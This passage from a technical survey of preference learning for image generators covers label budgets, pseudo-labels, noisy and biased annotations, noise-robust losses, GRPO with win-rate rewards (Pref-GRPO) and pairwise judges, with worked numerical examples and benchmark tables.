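Without any preference training, BLIP ordered 57.8 percent of the test pairs correctly. The first 1,000 prompts added about 5 points, and the next 7,000 added only 2. The backbone mattered as much as the amount of data, since BLIP trained on 1,000 prompts matched CLIP trained on 8,000. Xu and colleagues expected more data to bring further gains, and VideoReward also kept improving as its training set grew. The test contains only 466 prompts, so differences of less than a point in the table could easily be due to chance.

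### Choosing what to label

Zhao and colleagues tested how many comparisons a good ranking needs, using a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, in place of the experts to judge Chinese paintings. It compared all 1,225 pairs in each group of 50 paintings. Rankings based on random samples of 612 pairs had an average correlation of 0.986 with the full ranking. This somewhat overstates how well half the pairs would do, because both rankings use the same 612 judgements and share any errors in them. Experts may also be less consistent than the VLM. In the actual dataset, any two paintings are at most two comparisons apart, so the sampled pairs connect them well.

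Choosing pairs carefully could reduce the number further. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a comparison adds information about the score gap in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first image wins. This product is 0.25 when the scores are equal, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. About 14 comparisons at a gap of 4 therefore provide as much information about the gap as one comparison between images with equal scores. This counts against the earlier argument for cross-prompt pairs, because the developer learns less from an obvious pair even though annotators are more often right about it.

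However, close pairs are useful only if their labels are reliable enough. When Zhao and colleagues trained on a VLM's judgements, giving close pairs less weight improved the result. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) also avoids ambiguous pairs, using PickScore to choose 5,000 pairs from each source dataset so that a small set of human labels can serve as a clean reference for correcting machine-made ones. But the pairs that PickScore rules out as ambiguous may be the ones where human labels would help the model most.

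Developers with a fixed budget also have to choose between more prompts and more labels per prompt. If each annotator is right 77.7 percent of the time, two votes on the same pair give about 0.40 bits of information in total, while one vote on each of two unrelated pairs gives 0.47. New prompts also show the model more kinds of content. Xu and colleagues used an algorithm that measures prompt similarity to choose 10,000 varied prompts for labelling. Their data-size experiment does not show whether more prompts or more labels per prompt would help more, because each added prompt brought all its pairs with it. A direct test would keep the number of pairs fixed and vary how many prompts they come from.

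### Labels from a model

If human labels are too expensive, a model can supply pseudo-labels, which are used as if people had given them. Zhao and colleagues did this with PSDistill, described earlier, which trains a VLM on scores computed from its own comparisons. Comparing every pair of about 3,000 paintings would have taken 4.5 million comparisons, but a small reference set reduced this to about 31,000.

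When the VLM rated paintings directly, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.504 with the experts' scores. Combining its comparisons of all the test paintings raised the correlation to 0.638. After training with PSDistill, the correlation was 0.709, even though the VLM rated each painting only once. The training paintings all showed flowers and birds, but the correlation also rose from 0.453 to 0.686 for landscapes and from 0.568 to 0.713 for figures.

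The test may favour PSDistill, because Zhao and colleagues computed the experts' scores from comparisons in much the same way as the pseudo-labels. The trained model's correlation with the plain average of the experts' ratings was 0.621. Pseudo-labels also can't teach the VLM about human preferences that its own judgements don't reflect. If the VLM consistently picks brighter images than people do, its pseudo-labels will repeat that bias.

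### Learning one person's taste

Labels are scarcest when a developer wants to learn what one user likes. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* (Dang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses as few as four comparisons from a new user. A VLM reads them and produces a list of numbers that represents the user's taste, and the image generator receives this list along with the prompt. GPT-4o judged the resulting images better than those of the generator Stable Cascade 76 percent of the time on average, but this doesn't measure how often the users themselves would have agreed. The method personalises the generator directly and doesn't produce a personal reward model.

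Four comparisons without ties have only 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers, so any given four pairs can sort users into at most 16 groups. The rest of what the system assumes about a user must come from other people's preferences and from the VLM's pretraining.

*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) learns personal rewards. In a controlled test with artificial preferences, it uses 100 pairs to fit the weights of each preference. For real people, it uses the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons and holds out 50 pairs from each for testing. These users are not typical, since the training set that Kirstain and colleagues used for PickScore averages about 133 pairs per user, and heavy users must have far more than many others.

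### Asking more about each image

Another option is to get more information from each image by asking about several attributes. Collins and colleagues expected this to help most when there were few training images. They tested this in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, the study described earlier, by training reward models on increasing numbers of images. They converted all labels to yes or no, so the 12 attributes could provide up to 12 bits per image in addition to the one bit from the overall judgement.

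For the same number of images, the model trained only on overall judgements was nevertheless more accurate. If every attribute label costs as much as an overall one, its advantage was even greater for the same budget. The AI-made attribute labels might explain this result, and so might the simple network that the experiment used on top of fixed image and text features.

The difference in accuracy hardly affected which images people preferred. Collins and colleagues had both reward models score new images and selected 194 pairs on which the models clearly disagreed. People preferred the image favoured by the model trained on overall judgements in 25.6 percent of votes and the image favoured by the model trained on attributes in 24.9 percent, and they were unsure in the other 49.5 percent. They were often unsure even more frequently when asked about a single attribute. In 83.2 percent of votes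 they were unsure which image was more disturbing, and in 98.6 percent they were unsure which was funnier.

Extra questions also seem to add little once the relevant ones are covered. In the earlier test with an artificial target, three quality attributes determined the target, and adding the others made little difference.

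## What is lost when labels are wrong or people disagree

Extra labels help less when many of them are wrong. Annotators sometimes click on the wrong image or misread the prompt. They also disagree because two images are almost equally good, or because they want different things from a picture. A single vote looks the same in each case, but each case affects a reward model differently.

### Slips, close calls and differences in taste

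*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) discusses two pairs from Pick-a-Pic. One prompt asks for the Titanic sinking into a glass of water. The recorded winner is clearly worse than the loser in both quality and match to the prompt, so the user probably chose it by mistake. The other prompt asks for a girl who used to be a cat. Of the 25 people the researchers asked about this pair, 18 preferred the recorded loser and the rest preferred the recorded winner. The original user was in the minority, but nothing suggests a mistake.

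*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) gives formulas for slips and close calls. A slip reverses the label and occurs with a fixed probability ε, however obvious the right answer is. In a close call, the better image wins with probability σ(d/ω), where d is the true score gap and ω measures how uncertain people are. At a gap of 2, the better image gets 88 percent of votes if ω is 1 and 73 percent if ω is 2. This is the Bradley–Terry model with every gap divided by ω, so the scores keep their order and relative spacing. Developers therefore don't need to remove close calls, and a vote of 55 to 45 is useful evidence that two images are about equally good.

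Asking the same person again helps to separate these causes. Someone with a firm preference should give the same answer twice, while slips and close calls often produce a different one. Asking several people also helps, because they rarely make the same random slip. A dataset with one vote per pair allows neither check.

### What random flips do to the score gap

Suppose people prefer image A to image B with probability p, and a slip reverses each vote with probability ε. The share of recorded votes for A is

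q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

If p is 0.90 and 10 percent of votes flip, the recorded share q is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when σ(d) equals q, so the learned gap d shrinks from log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. The table shows other cases.

| True preference for A | True gap | Learned gap, 10% flips | Learned gap, 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
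| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 0.66 |
| 0.98 | 4.00 | 2.05 | 0.81 |

If a fraction ε of the votes are flipped, the learned reward gap between two images can't exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), however much better one image is. This limit is 2.20 for 10 percent flips and 0.85 for 30 percent. It assumes that the network learns the average of many similar votes. A network that memorises single votes will fit the flipped ones too.

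As long as fewer than half the votes flip, the better image in each pair is still more likely to win the vote, so it still gets the higher score. Im and Li prove a related result for language models trained directly on comparisons. With enough examples and clearly separated preferences, the error rate stays near zero as flips increase, but preferences that are harder to separate require far more data. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that the accuracy of language reward models declines gradually as more training labels are made random. Accuracy on RewardBench was 75.7 percent with half the labels random and 53.2 percent with all of them random. It held up better on safety questions than on reasoning, perhaps because safety preferences are clearer.

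Uniform flips can still change the order of images that nobody compared directly, because they shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones. Suppose A truly beats C by 6 points, B beats D by 2, and D beats C by 3, so A is one point above B. With 10 percent flips, the learned gaps are 2.18, 1.42 and 1.83. A is then 2.18 points above C, but B is 3.25 points above C, so B wrongly ranks above A. Comparing A and B directly would reduce this problem, which is another reason to collect comparisons that connect the images well.

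Labelling mistakes that favour one kind of image can reverse the result of even a direct comparison. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer a natural-looking image to an oversaturated one, but one in five of them votes for the oversaturated image by mistake, perhaps because they see only small thumbnails. If nobody makes the opposite mistake, the natural image gets 0.8 × 60 = 48 percent of the recorded votes. Collecting more votes with the same bias would make the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

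A bias towards one side of the screen is less harmful if the software places the images at random. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, show that such errors then act like uniform label flips. If annotators wrongly reverse 20 percent of the comparisons the right-hand image should win and none of those the left-hand image should win, the overall flip rate is 10 percent. Nishimori and colleagues also apply the argument to annotators who favour one model's outputs regardless of quality, but random placement doesn't spread those errors evenly because they always help the same model.

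Flipped labels in a test set make a reward model look worse than it is. If a tenth of the labels are wrong, a model that orders 80 percent of pairs correctly will match only 74 percent of the labels (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 74).

### Losses that allow for flips

Several losses try to limit the damage. For a recorded winner that leads by d, let L₊ = −log σ(d) be the usual loss and L₋ = −log σ(−d) the loss for the opposite label. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare two ways of combining them:

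Label smoothing: (1 − ε)L₊ + εL₋

Unbiased loss: ((1 − ε)L₊ − εL₋) / (1 − 2ε)

The unbiased loss was developed for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a generator on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the loss also works for reward models.

Label smoothing treats every label as slightly uncertain. With ε = 0.10, a single vote can push the gap only to 2.20, which prevents the unlimited growth described earlier. But smoothing makes the compression worse, reducing the learned gap from 1.52 to 1.13 in the example where 82 percent of recorded votes are for A. With the unbiased loss, the weights on the two outcomes average 0.90 and 0.10, as if no vote had flipped, and the learned gap returns to 2.20.

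Another option is to keep the usual loss but include the flips in the predicted probability:

L = −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d))

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives a reward-model loss that is equivalent to this one, apart from a constant, when its parameter a equals ε/(1 − ε). With enough votes, it also recovers the gap of 2.20. The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap wider after one vote, with ε = 0.10. A negative number means the loss narrows the gap.

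| Current lead of the recorded winner | Usual loss | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss | Flips in the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

The last loss gives little weight to a vote that contradicts a 4-point lead in the network's scores, because such a vote is probably a mistake. This is risky early in training, when those scores may be wrong. The unbiased loss has the opposite weakness, because it keeps pushing the gap wider even when the recorded winner is far ahead. Nothing in this loss stops a network that can memorise single votes from widening the gap further.

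These methods need a value for ε. Chowdhury and colleagues assume it is known in their theory and tune it on held-out data in practice. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) warns that such estimates can be brittle in reward modelling. Setting ε too high can be worse than making no correction. If a developer assumes that 20 percent of labels are flipped when the true rate is 10 percent, the unbiased loss weights the two outcomes in the example at 1.03 and −0.03, and the best score gap becomes infinite. With label smoothing, a wrong value only changes how much the scores shrink.

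Nishimori and colleagues avoid estimating ε by using a symmetric loss, such as 1 − σ(d), in which the losses for a label and its opposite add up to a constant. Uniform flips multiply the part of this loss that depends on the scores by 1 − 2ε, so the same scores remain best at any flip rate below half. However, if A gets 82 percent of votes, this loss keeps falling as the gap d grows, so the scores show that A is better but not by how much. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for reinforcement learning to improve on the original generator, though it doesn't guarantee the best possible generator.

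No loss function can restore the information that flipped labels destroy. In the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues, flipping a fraction ε of the labels multiplies the bound on the error by 1/(1 − 2ε). Returning the bound to its value without flips takes about 1.6 times as many comparisons when 10 percent of labels are flipped, and 6.3 times as many when 30 percent are.

Tests of the unbiased loss on language models have given conflicting results. Chowdhury and colleagues found that it handled flipped labels better than plain DPO and label smoothing. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), a model trained with the unbiased loss won only 44.4 percent of comparisons against plain DPO on one dataset with 20 percent flipped labels, and 40.2 percent on another. The paper's own method, which corrects labels more strongly when they seem less reliable, won 56.5 and 60.5 percent. The unbiased loss's constant push on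 the gaps may explain this poor result, but the experiments in the paper's table don't test that explanation.

Most of these tests flip labels at random, which is the easiest kind of error to correct. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also flips labels by answer length to favour shorter answers. Its method, which reduces the influence of pairs with large gaps, did better than other robust methods on both kinds of flips. A comparable test for images could flip labels in favour of the more saturated image.

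### Strict and lenient raters

Ratings have a different problem, because a person can be consistently strict or lenient. Suppose rater i gives image x the rating

y = q(x) + b_i + e

where q(x) is the image's quality, b_i is the rater's bias and e is a random error that averages zero. Squared error makes the network predict the average rating of images that it can't tell apart. If N similar images each get one rating, and R raters share the work equally, the variance of that average is

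var(b)/R + var(e)/N

With 10 raters, 1,000 images and both variances at 0.5, the bias term is 0.05 and the random error term is 0.0005. Doubling the number of images halves only the random error term, so the developer needs more raters to reduce the bias term.

If the developer assigns images at random and every rater sees every kind, the remaining bias shifts all the scores by about the same amount and doesn't change their order. Bias is more serious when raters see different kinds of images. If the strictest rater gets all the portraits, the network learns to score portraits lower, and more ratings from the same people won't correct this.

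When one person compares images A and B, the bias cancels out:

(q(A) + b_i + e_A) − (q(B) + b_i + e_B) = q(A) − q(B) + e_A − e_B

A paired comparison cancels a rater's bias only if the bias is the same for both images. If a rater adds a point for bright colours, the bias remains when only one image is bright.

A developer who wants to keep the ratings can standardise them for each rater by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the standard deviation. If a strict rater gives three images 1, 2 and 3 and a lenient rater gives the same images 3, 4 and 5, both sets become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. This works if the raters see similar images, but if the second rater had instead received better images, standardisation would erase a real difference. Standardised scores also no longer correspond to particular grades on the original scale. If every rater scores some of the same images, the developer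 can estimate the raters' biases directly, because differences between raters on those images can't come from image quality.

Slips also affect ratings. If a random grade from 1 to 5 replaces 10 percent of ratings, an image that deserves a 5 averages 4.8 and one that deserves a 1 averages 1.2. The order stays the same and, unlike in comparisons, every gap between average ratings shrinks by the same proportion. With pass/fail labels, slips can move the zero point. Suppose annotators pass a fifth of the images that should fail but never fail an image that should pass. An image with a 40 percent chance of deserving a pass then gets one 52 percent of the time, and its score rises above zero.

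### Votes, filtering and the loss in HPSv3

To reduce labeling mistakes in HPDv3, Ma and colleagues collected 9 to 19 votes on each pair they sent to annotators. If each annotator is right 77.7 percent of the time, as estimated earlier for ImageReward, and mistakes are independent, the majority of nine votes is right 97 percent of the time, but voting does not correct errors that most annotators share.

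Ma and colleagues then kept only the pairs with a confidence of at least 95 percent. They don't define confidence, but it isn't simply the share of votes, since one of their examples has a confidence of 0.98 with 8 of 9 votes. This filter applies to 652,000 of HPSv3's 1.52 million training pairs. The other pairs include random samples from Pick-a-Pic and ImageRewardDB, choices by Midjourney users, and HPDv2 pairs that a separate model selected.

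Filtering by agreement removes close calls along with unreliable labels. If a filter requires at least eight of nine votes for the same image, it keeps 77 percent of pairs on which people truly split 90 to 10, but only 7 percent of those on which they split 60 to 40. The reward model therefore trains on few close pairs, as it does when a minimum difference between ratings is required. The close pairs that pass look one-sided by chance, so the model learns wide score gaps from them.

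The developer could instead keep every pair and use the share of votes as a soft label. The learned gap then reflects the split, as in the earlier example of 69 votes to 31. A split of 60 to 40 gives a gap of 0.41.

HPSv3 accounts for the remaining doubt in its loss. For each image, the network predicts a mean score and a measure of uncertainty, which define a normal distribution of possible scores. The probability that A beats B is the average of σ(r_A − r_B) over scores r_A and r_B drawn from these distributions. If A's mean is 2 points higher and there is no uncertainty, this probability is 88 percent. If both scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, it falls to about 77 percent. A vote for B then adds less to the loss, so a wrong label has less influence.

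Ma and colleagues compared this loss with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the same 7-billion-parameter backbone:

| Test set | Bradley–Terry loss | Uncertainty-aware loss |
|---|---|---|
| ImageRewardDB | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| HPDv2 | 85.3 | 85.4 |
| HPDv3 | 76.3 | 76.9 |

The largest gain is on Pick-a-Pic, whose training pairs did not go through the agreement filter. This is consistent with the loss helping when labels are unreliable. The other gains are below one point, and the paper reports no repeated runs. It also doesn't include a version of HPSv3 trained without the filter, so the filter's effect on accuracy is unknown.

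Before training their reward model, Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts instead of filtering individual pairs. This can remove mistaken votes while keeping close calls, provided that the test for carelessness doesn't also exclude people with unusual taste.

### Minority tastes

A single score can misrepresent everyone's preferences when tastes differ. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer vivid images by a gap of 2, and 30 percent prefer muted ones by the same gap. Vivid images get 65 percent of all votes, so the learned gap is 0.63, which is a mild preference for vivid images even though each person strongly prefers one or the other. A generator trained on this score will move towards vivid images for everyone. More votes would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't help the minority, who would need a reward model that can score the same image differently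 for different users.

Zhang and colleagues give unusual labels less weight in Adaptive-DPO, a method for training image generators directly. During training, they keep several versions of the generator and check how strongly each one favours the recorded winner. They then multiply two numbers, one that is high when the versions favour the recorded loser and one that is high when they disagree with each other. With u as the product, the pair's weight is

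W = 1 / (1 + k₁u)

where k₁ is 10 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. A pair with u = 0.3 keeps a quarter of its weight. Because the two numbers are multiplied, an obvious slip that all versions contradict equally may still keep most of its weight. When Zhang and colleagues flipped 20 percent of the labels as a check, pairs with a higher u were more likely to be flipped ones.

Adaptive-DPO reduces the influence of both labeling mistakes and minority tastes, and can't distinguish between them. This is reasonable if the goal is one generator for the average user. But the scores used to evaluate it come from models such as PickScore and ImageReward, which also learned an average taste, so they can't show whether people with minority tastes are worse off.

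### Noise tests on Pick-a-Pic

The recent experiments on Pick-a-Pic labels train image generators directly, so they measure how bad labels affect the generator, not a reward model's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues flipped random labels before training two generators with DPO, then scored the results with ImageReward. The table shows how much of the original improvement was lost.

| Flipped labels | Expected loss of signal | Improvement lost, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Improvement lost, SDXL |
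|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 35% | 22% |
| 20% | 40% | 52% | 47% |
| 30% | 60% | 68% | 58% |

The second column follows from the flip formula. When the gap is still zero, flips multiply the average gradient on it by 1 − 2ε. The results for SDXL are close to this prediction, so much of the damage may come from a weaker training signal. Even with 30 percent of the labels flipped, both generators scored higher than before training.

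On the original labels, Stable Diffusion 1.5 reached an ImageReward score of 0.16 with plain DPO, 0.20 with the unbiased loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, and 0.43 with Adaptive-DPO. With 30 percent of the labels flipped, Adaptive-DPO reached 0.31, still higher than plain DPO on the original labels. Zhang and colleagues also replaced each human label with the majority vote of the user and four automatic scorers, which raised plain DPO to 0.32.

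*Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) takes soft labels from a reward model instead of human votes. Its method, SmPO-Diffusion, scores both images in each pair with PickScore and treats the higher-scoring one as the winner. It rescales the scores to a range of one point, computes the winner's probability P with the Bradley–Terry formula, and multiplies the gap in the DPO loss by γ(2P − 1), where γ is 10. If PickScore rates the images equally, the factor is zero and the pair has no effect. If the scores differ by the full range, P is 0.73 and the factor is 4.6.

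SmPO's soft labels reduce the influence of close pairs, but they do not capture disagreement between people. PickScore may give two images equal scores because everyone finds them similar or because half of users love one and half love the other. The soft labels also account for only part of SmPO's improvement over DPO. The median ImageReward score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 rose from 0.19 with DPO to 0.78 after Lu and colleagues improved how they estimate the noisy intermediate images used in training, and adding the soft labels raised it to 0.89.

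Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Noisy Preferences*, blame much of the noise on labels that combine several qualities. In the bicycle example, C is more attractive than B but has the wrong door colour, so choosing either image teaches the generator something unwanted. Their method, Semi-DPO, first selects the pairs on which five automatic scorers all agree with the human label. According to the paper, this leaves 176,999 pairs, or 21 percent of the untied pairs in Pick-a-Pic's second version.

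The labels on the other 79 percent may still be correct. If five independent scorers were each right 73 percent of the time, all five would agree with a correct label only 21 percent of the time. Semi-DPO trains the generator on the selected pairs, uses it to relabel the rest, and trains it again on the relabelled pairs it is confident about. Two rounds raised the trained generator's ImageReward score from 0.57 to 0.82, but this test favours the method because ImageReward was one of the five scorers that selected the pairs. On the GenEval benchmark, Semi-DPO beat DPO by 4.3 points with Stable Diffusion 1.5 but by only 0.4 with SDXL.

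Even a correct label can mislead training if both images are poor. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, point to Pick-a-Pic winners with visible defects or unnatural colours. They instead create pairs without votes by having an older model redraw the most prominent part of a professional photograph and treating the original as the winner. After a first stage that moves the generator towards real photographs, 512 such pairs gave results comparable to those of existing preference methods on automatic measures. These labels are rarely wrong, but they cover only the kinds of damage that the redrawing model causes and do not show which of two undamaged images people would prefer.

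## Training the image generator with each kind of reward or label

Ratings give scores a zero point and a unit, but these matter less when developers train a generator with GRPO, because the algorithm removes both before using the scores. Developers can also skip the reward model and train the generator directly on the labels, with Diffusion-DPO for comparisons or Diffusion-KTO for likes and dislikes.

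### How GRPO uses a score

GRPO converts each score r_i in a prompt's group of images into an advantage, which is positive for images that score above the group's average and negative for those below it:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 have a mean of 0.815 and a standard deviation of 0.0112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the same advantages. Subtracting the mean removes any offset specific to the prompt, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale. It therefore doesn't matter here that a reward model trained on comparisons has no zero point.

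The algorithm then makes images with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. To do this it needs probabilities, but a flow-matching generator normally follows a fixed path from the starting noise to the picture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, describe the usual solution, Flow-GRPO, which adds fresh random noise at each step of generation so that every step has a probability. Let ρ be the probability of a step under the current generator divided by its probability under the version that made the image. Training maximises the average of

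min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − η, 1 + η) × A)

minus a penalty for drifting from the original generator. The clip limits ρ to the range from 1 − η to 1 + η. If η is 0.2, a step with a positive advantage stops influencing the generator once it is 1.2 times as probable as before, which keeps one group of images from changing the generator too much.

GRPO scores each image relative to the others in its group, so it ignores whether the group as a whole is good or bad. Suppose a reward model trained on ratings gives the images for a difficult prompt 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and those for an easy prompt 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 4.9. Both groups get the same advantages, so training reinforces the best of four bad images as strongly as the best of four excellent ones. Filtering and weighted fine-tuning both need absolute scores. A filter with a cut-off of 4.2, like the one Liang and colleagues used for Muse, would keep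 every image for the easy prompt and none for the difficult one. In the weighted fine-tuning of Lee and colleagues, an image with a reward near zero has little effect on training.

### Trivial differences at full strength

Dividing by the standard deviation can amplify small errors in the reward model. If four images are equally good but these errors make their scores differ by a hundredth of a point, their advantages are as large as those of four images whose scores differ greatly. Random errors largely cancel out over many groups. But if the reward model consistently scores saturated colours slightly too high, the generator learns to oversaturate.

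Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of reward hacking. A group with trivial differences influences the generator about as strongly as a group with real ones, because the deviations from the mean shrink along with the group's standard deviation, σ. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that updates grow as the scores get closer together, because the gradient contains the factor 1/σ.

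The evidence comes from training the generator FLUX.1-dev with two reward models that score each image on its own. With HPSv2, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more gradually towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores lie closer together within a group than UnifiedReward's, which fits the explanation, but two reward models are too few to establish the link.

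A developer could subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The group with scores from 0.80 to 0.83 would then have a hundredth of the influence of the group with scores from 1 to 4. But the size of the score gaps would again affect the updates, and training the reward model on comparisons can stretch those gaps unevenly. Wang and colleagues also argue that shrinking or clipping the advantages only weakens the updates, and that the generator would still learn to increase an unreliable score.

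### Win rates instead of scores

Their method, Pref-GRPO, replaces the scores with the verdicts of a pairwise judge. The judge compares the images in a group of G with one another, and the reward for image i is its win rate:

w_i = (number of comparisons that image i wins) / (G − 1)

GRPO then normalises the win rates as it would normalise scores, which removes their original spread. If the verdicts put four images in a consistent order, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages are again −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Wang and colleagues' explanation that win rates help because they spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 is therefore incomplete.

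Win rates change the relative spacing. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.95 give advantages of −0.74, −0.57, −0.41 and 1.72, so the last image dominates. Win rates reduce its advantage to 1.34. In a group of eight, an image with a single outlying score can reach an advantage of 2.65, while win rates from a consistent order give the top image 1.53. An image whose extreme score comes from a flaw in the reward model therefore has less influence with win rates, although it still ranks first.

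Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with eight images per prompt. They used UnifiedReward-Think as the judge. It did poorly when Su and colleagues used it to rate single images, but here it does the task it was trained to do. The table compares it with other rewards. UniGenBench is Wang and colleagues' own benchmark, in which the AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether images meet the requirements of 600 prompts.

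| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 | 1.27 |
| HPSv2 score | 58.77 | 59.31 | 22.62 | 1.34 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 22.61 | 1.30 |
| UnifiedReward score | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 | 1.38 |
| Win rate from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 | 1.39 |
| Win rate from UnifiedReward-Think (Pref-GRPO) | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 | 1.44 |

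Pref-GRPO beat the UnifiedReward score by 5.8 points on UniGenBench, with gains of about 12 points each in logical reasoning and text rendering. On GenEval, which another team designed, it led by 3.3 points.

To separate the effect of using win rates from the effect of changing the reward model, Wang and colleagues also converted UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, with the higher-scoring image winning each comparison. This removed much of the drift toward darkness in the example images, and they conclude that relative comparison is the main stabilising factor. But the conversion added only 0.7 points on UniGenBench and 0.9 on GenEval, so most of the benchmark gain came with the change of reward model.

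The automatic measures can't show whether Pref-GRPO prevents reward hacking, because PickScore and ImageReward both rose when HPSv2 was the reward, even though the images became oversaturated. The evidence that Pref-GRPO prevents it comes from example images, and blind votes by people would be stronger.

Pref-GRPO also worked well when some verdicts were wrong. When Wang and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the verdicts at random during training, the UniGenBench result fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above the result of training with any of the scores. Each win rate averages seven verdicts, so single mistakes matter little. On average, random flips pull all win rates towards 0.5 by the same proportion, and GRPO's normalisation reverses this shift.

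Combining scores with win rates can still improve some results. Adding a CLIP score to the reward raised the UniGenBench result to 70.02 and the GenEval result to 71.26, but lowered ImageReward from 1.44 to 1.41. The images showed no obvious signs of reward hacking.

### The cost of comparing every pair

Scoring 16 images takes 16 evaluations, but comparing every pair takes 16 × 15 / 2 = 120. Wang and colleagues measured the time this adds to each training step, with four prompts per step and four graphics processors running the reward model.

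| Images per prompt | Scores per step | Time for scores | Comparisons per step | Time for comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 3 s | 112 | 7 s |
| 16 | 64 | 5 s | 480 | 22 s |

With 16 images, the judge had 7.5 times as much to evaluate but took only 4.4 times as long, because the reward server processes many requests in parallel. Wang and colleagues consider the extra time moderate, and their main experiment needed only eight images per prompt. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size, so larger groups soon need much more computation.

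### Verdicts that depend on the order

A pairwise judge's choice can also depend on which image comes first. Comparing every pair in both orders, as Lai and colleagues did, would take 240 comparisons per prompt with 16 images. The formula in *Pref-GRPO* covers both orders, but the number of requests per step matches one comparison per pair.

Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good images 60 percent of the time, and the software always shows the image with the lower number first. In a group of equally good images, the lowest-numbered image then wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average, and the highest-numbered wins 40 percent. This adds noise, which GRPO magnifies when the images are close in quality. It doesn't push the generator towards a particular style, because the numbering is unrelated to what the images show.

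*ReinDriveGen*, the project on generated driving scenes, avoids the problem by building symmetry into the judge. A backbone turns each picture of a vehicle into a list of numbers. A small network then reads two lists in both orders and produces the scores s₁₂ and s₂₁. The probability that the first picture is better is

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ((s₁₂ − s₂₁) / 2)

Swapping the pictures reverses the sign inside the brackets, so the two probabilities always sum to one. If the small network adds 0.5 to the score of whichever picture comes first, the 0.5 appears in both scores and cancels. Scoring the pair in both orders takes little extra compute because the backbone needs to process each picture only once. A VLM that reads both pictures together would have to process every pair twice.

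*ReinDriveGen* also counts a comparison as a win only when its judge is at least 85 percent confident, so two nearly equal images earn no wins against each other. This threshold handles trivial differences more directly than the win rates in Pref-GRPO, which require a winner in every comparison, however close the images are.

### Joint comparison and separate scores

The extra work is worthwhile only if a model judges better when given both images. *DyCoRM* (Qian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the same paired data. Annotators first wrote criteria suited to each pair of generated images, such as the realism of wood grain or the direction of the light, then compared the images on each criterion and overall. The dataset contains 23,378 pairs and 94,572 labelled criteria.

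In one version of the model, a VLM scored each image separately, and the difference between the scores gave the probability that one image was preferred. In the other, the VLM took both images as input and produced one comparison score. Both versions used the same labels and a cross-entropy loss with a target of 0.5 for ties. Qian and colleagues report that joint comparison was consistently better but give no figures.

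Other tests suggest that any advantage is small when the task is only to predict which image people prefer. DyCoRM ordered 67.2 percent of pairs correctly on ImageRewardDB, 73.4 on Pick-a-Pic, 85.1 on HPDv2 and 77.2 on HPDv3. HPSv3, a pointwise scorer, was within 0.6 points of DyCoRM on all four. The two models also differ in their backbones and training data, so this is only a rough comparison. On single criteria from Qian and colleagues' benchmark, DyCoRM scored 69.7 percent and HPSv3 scored 51.1, but HPSv3 was not trained to apply criteria.

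DyCoRM's loss does not force its verdict to reverse when the images swap places. Qian and colleagues used the model to choose among finished images, not to train a generator. Higher reward-model accuracy might not lead to a better generator, since SoliReward's reward models for video had similar accuracy but produced very different generators.

### Diffusion-DPO: learning from pairs directly

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives three reasons to use direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs new images for every update, it needs several large models in memory, and the generator can exploit flaws in the reward model.

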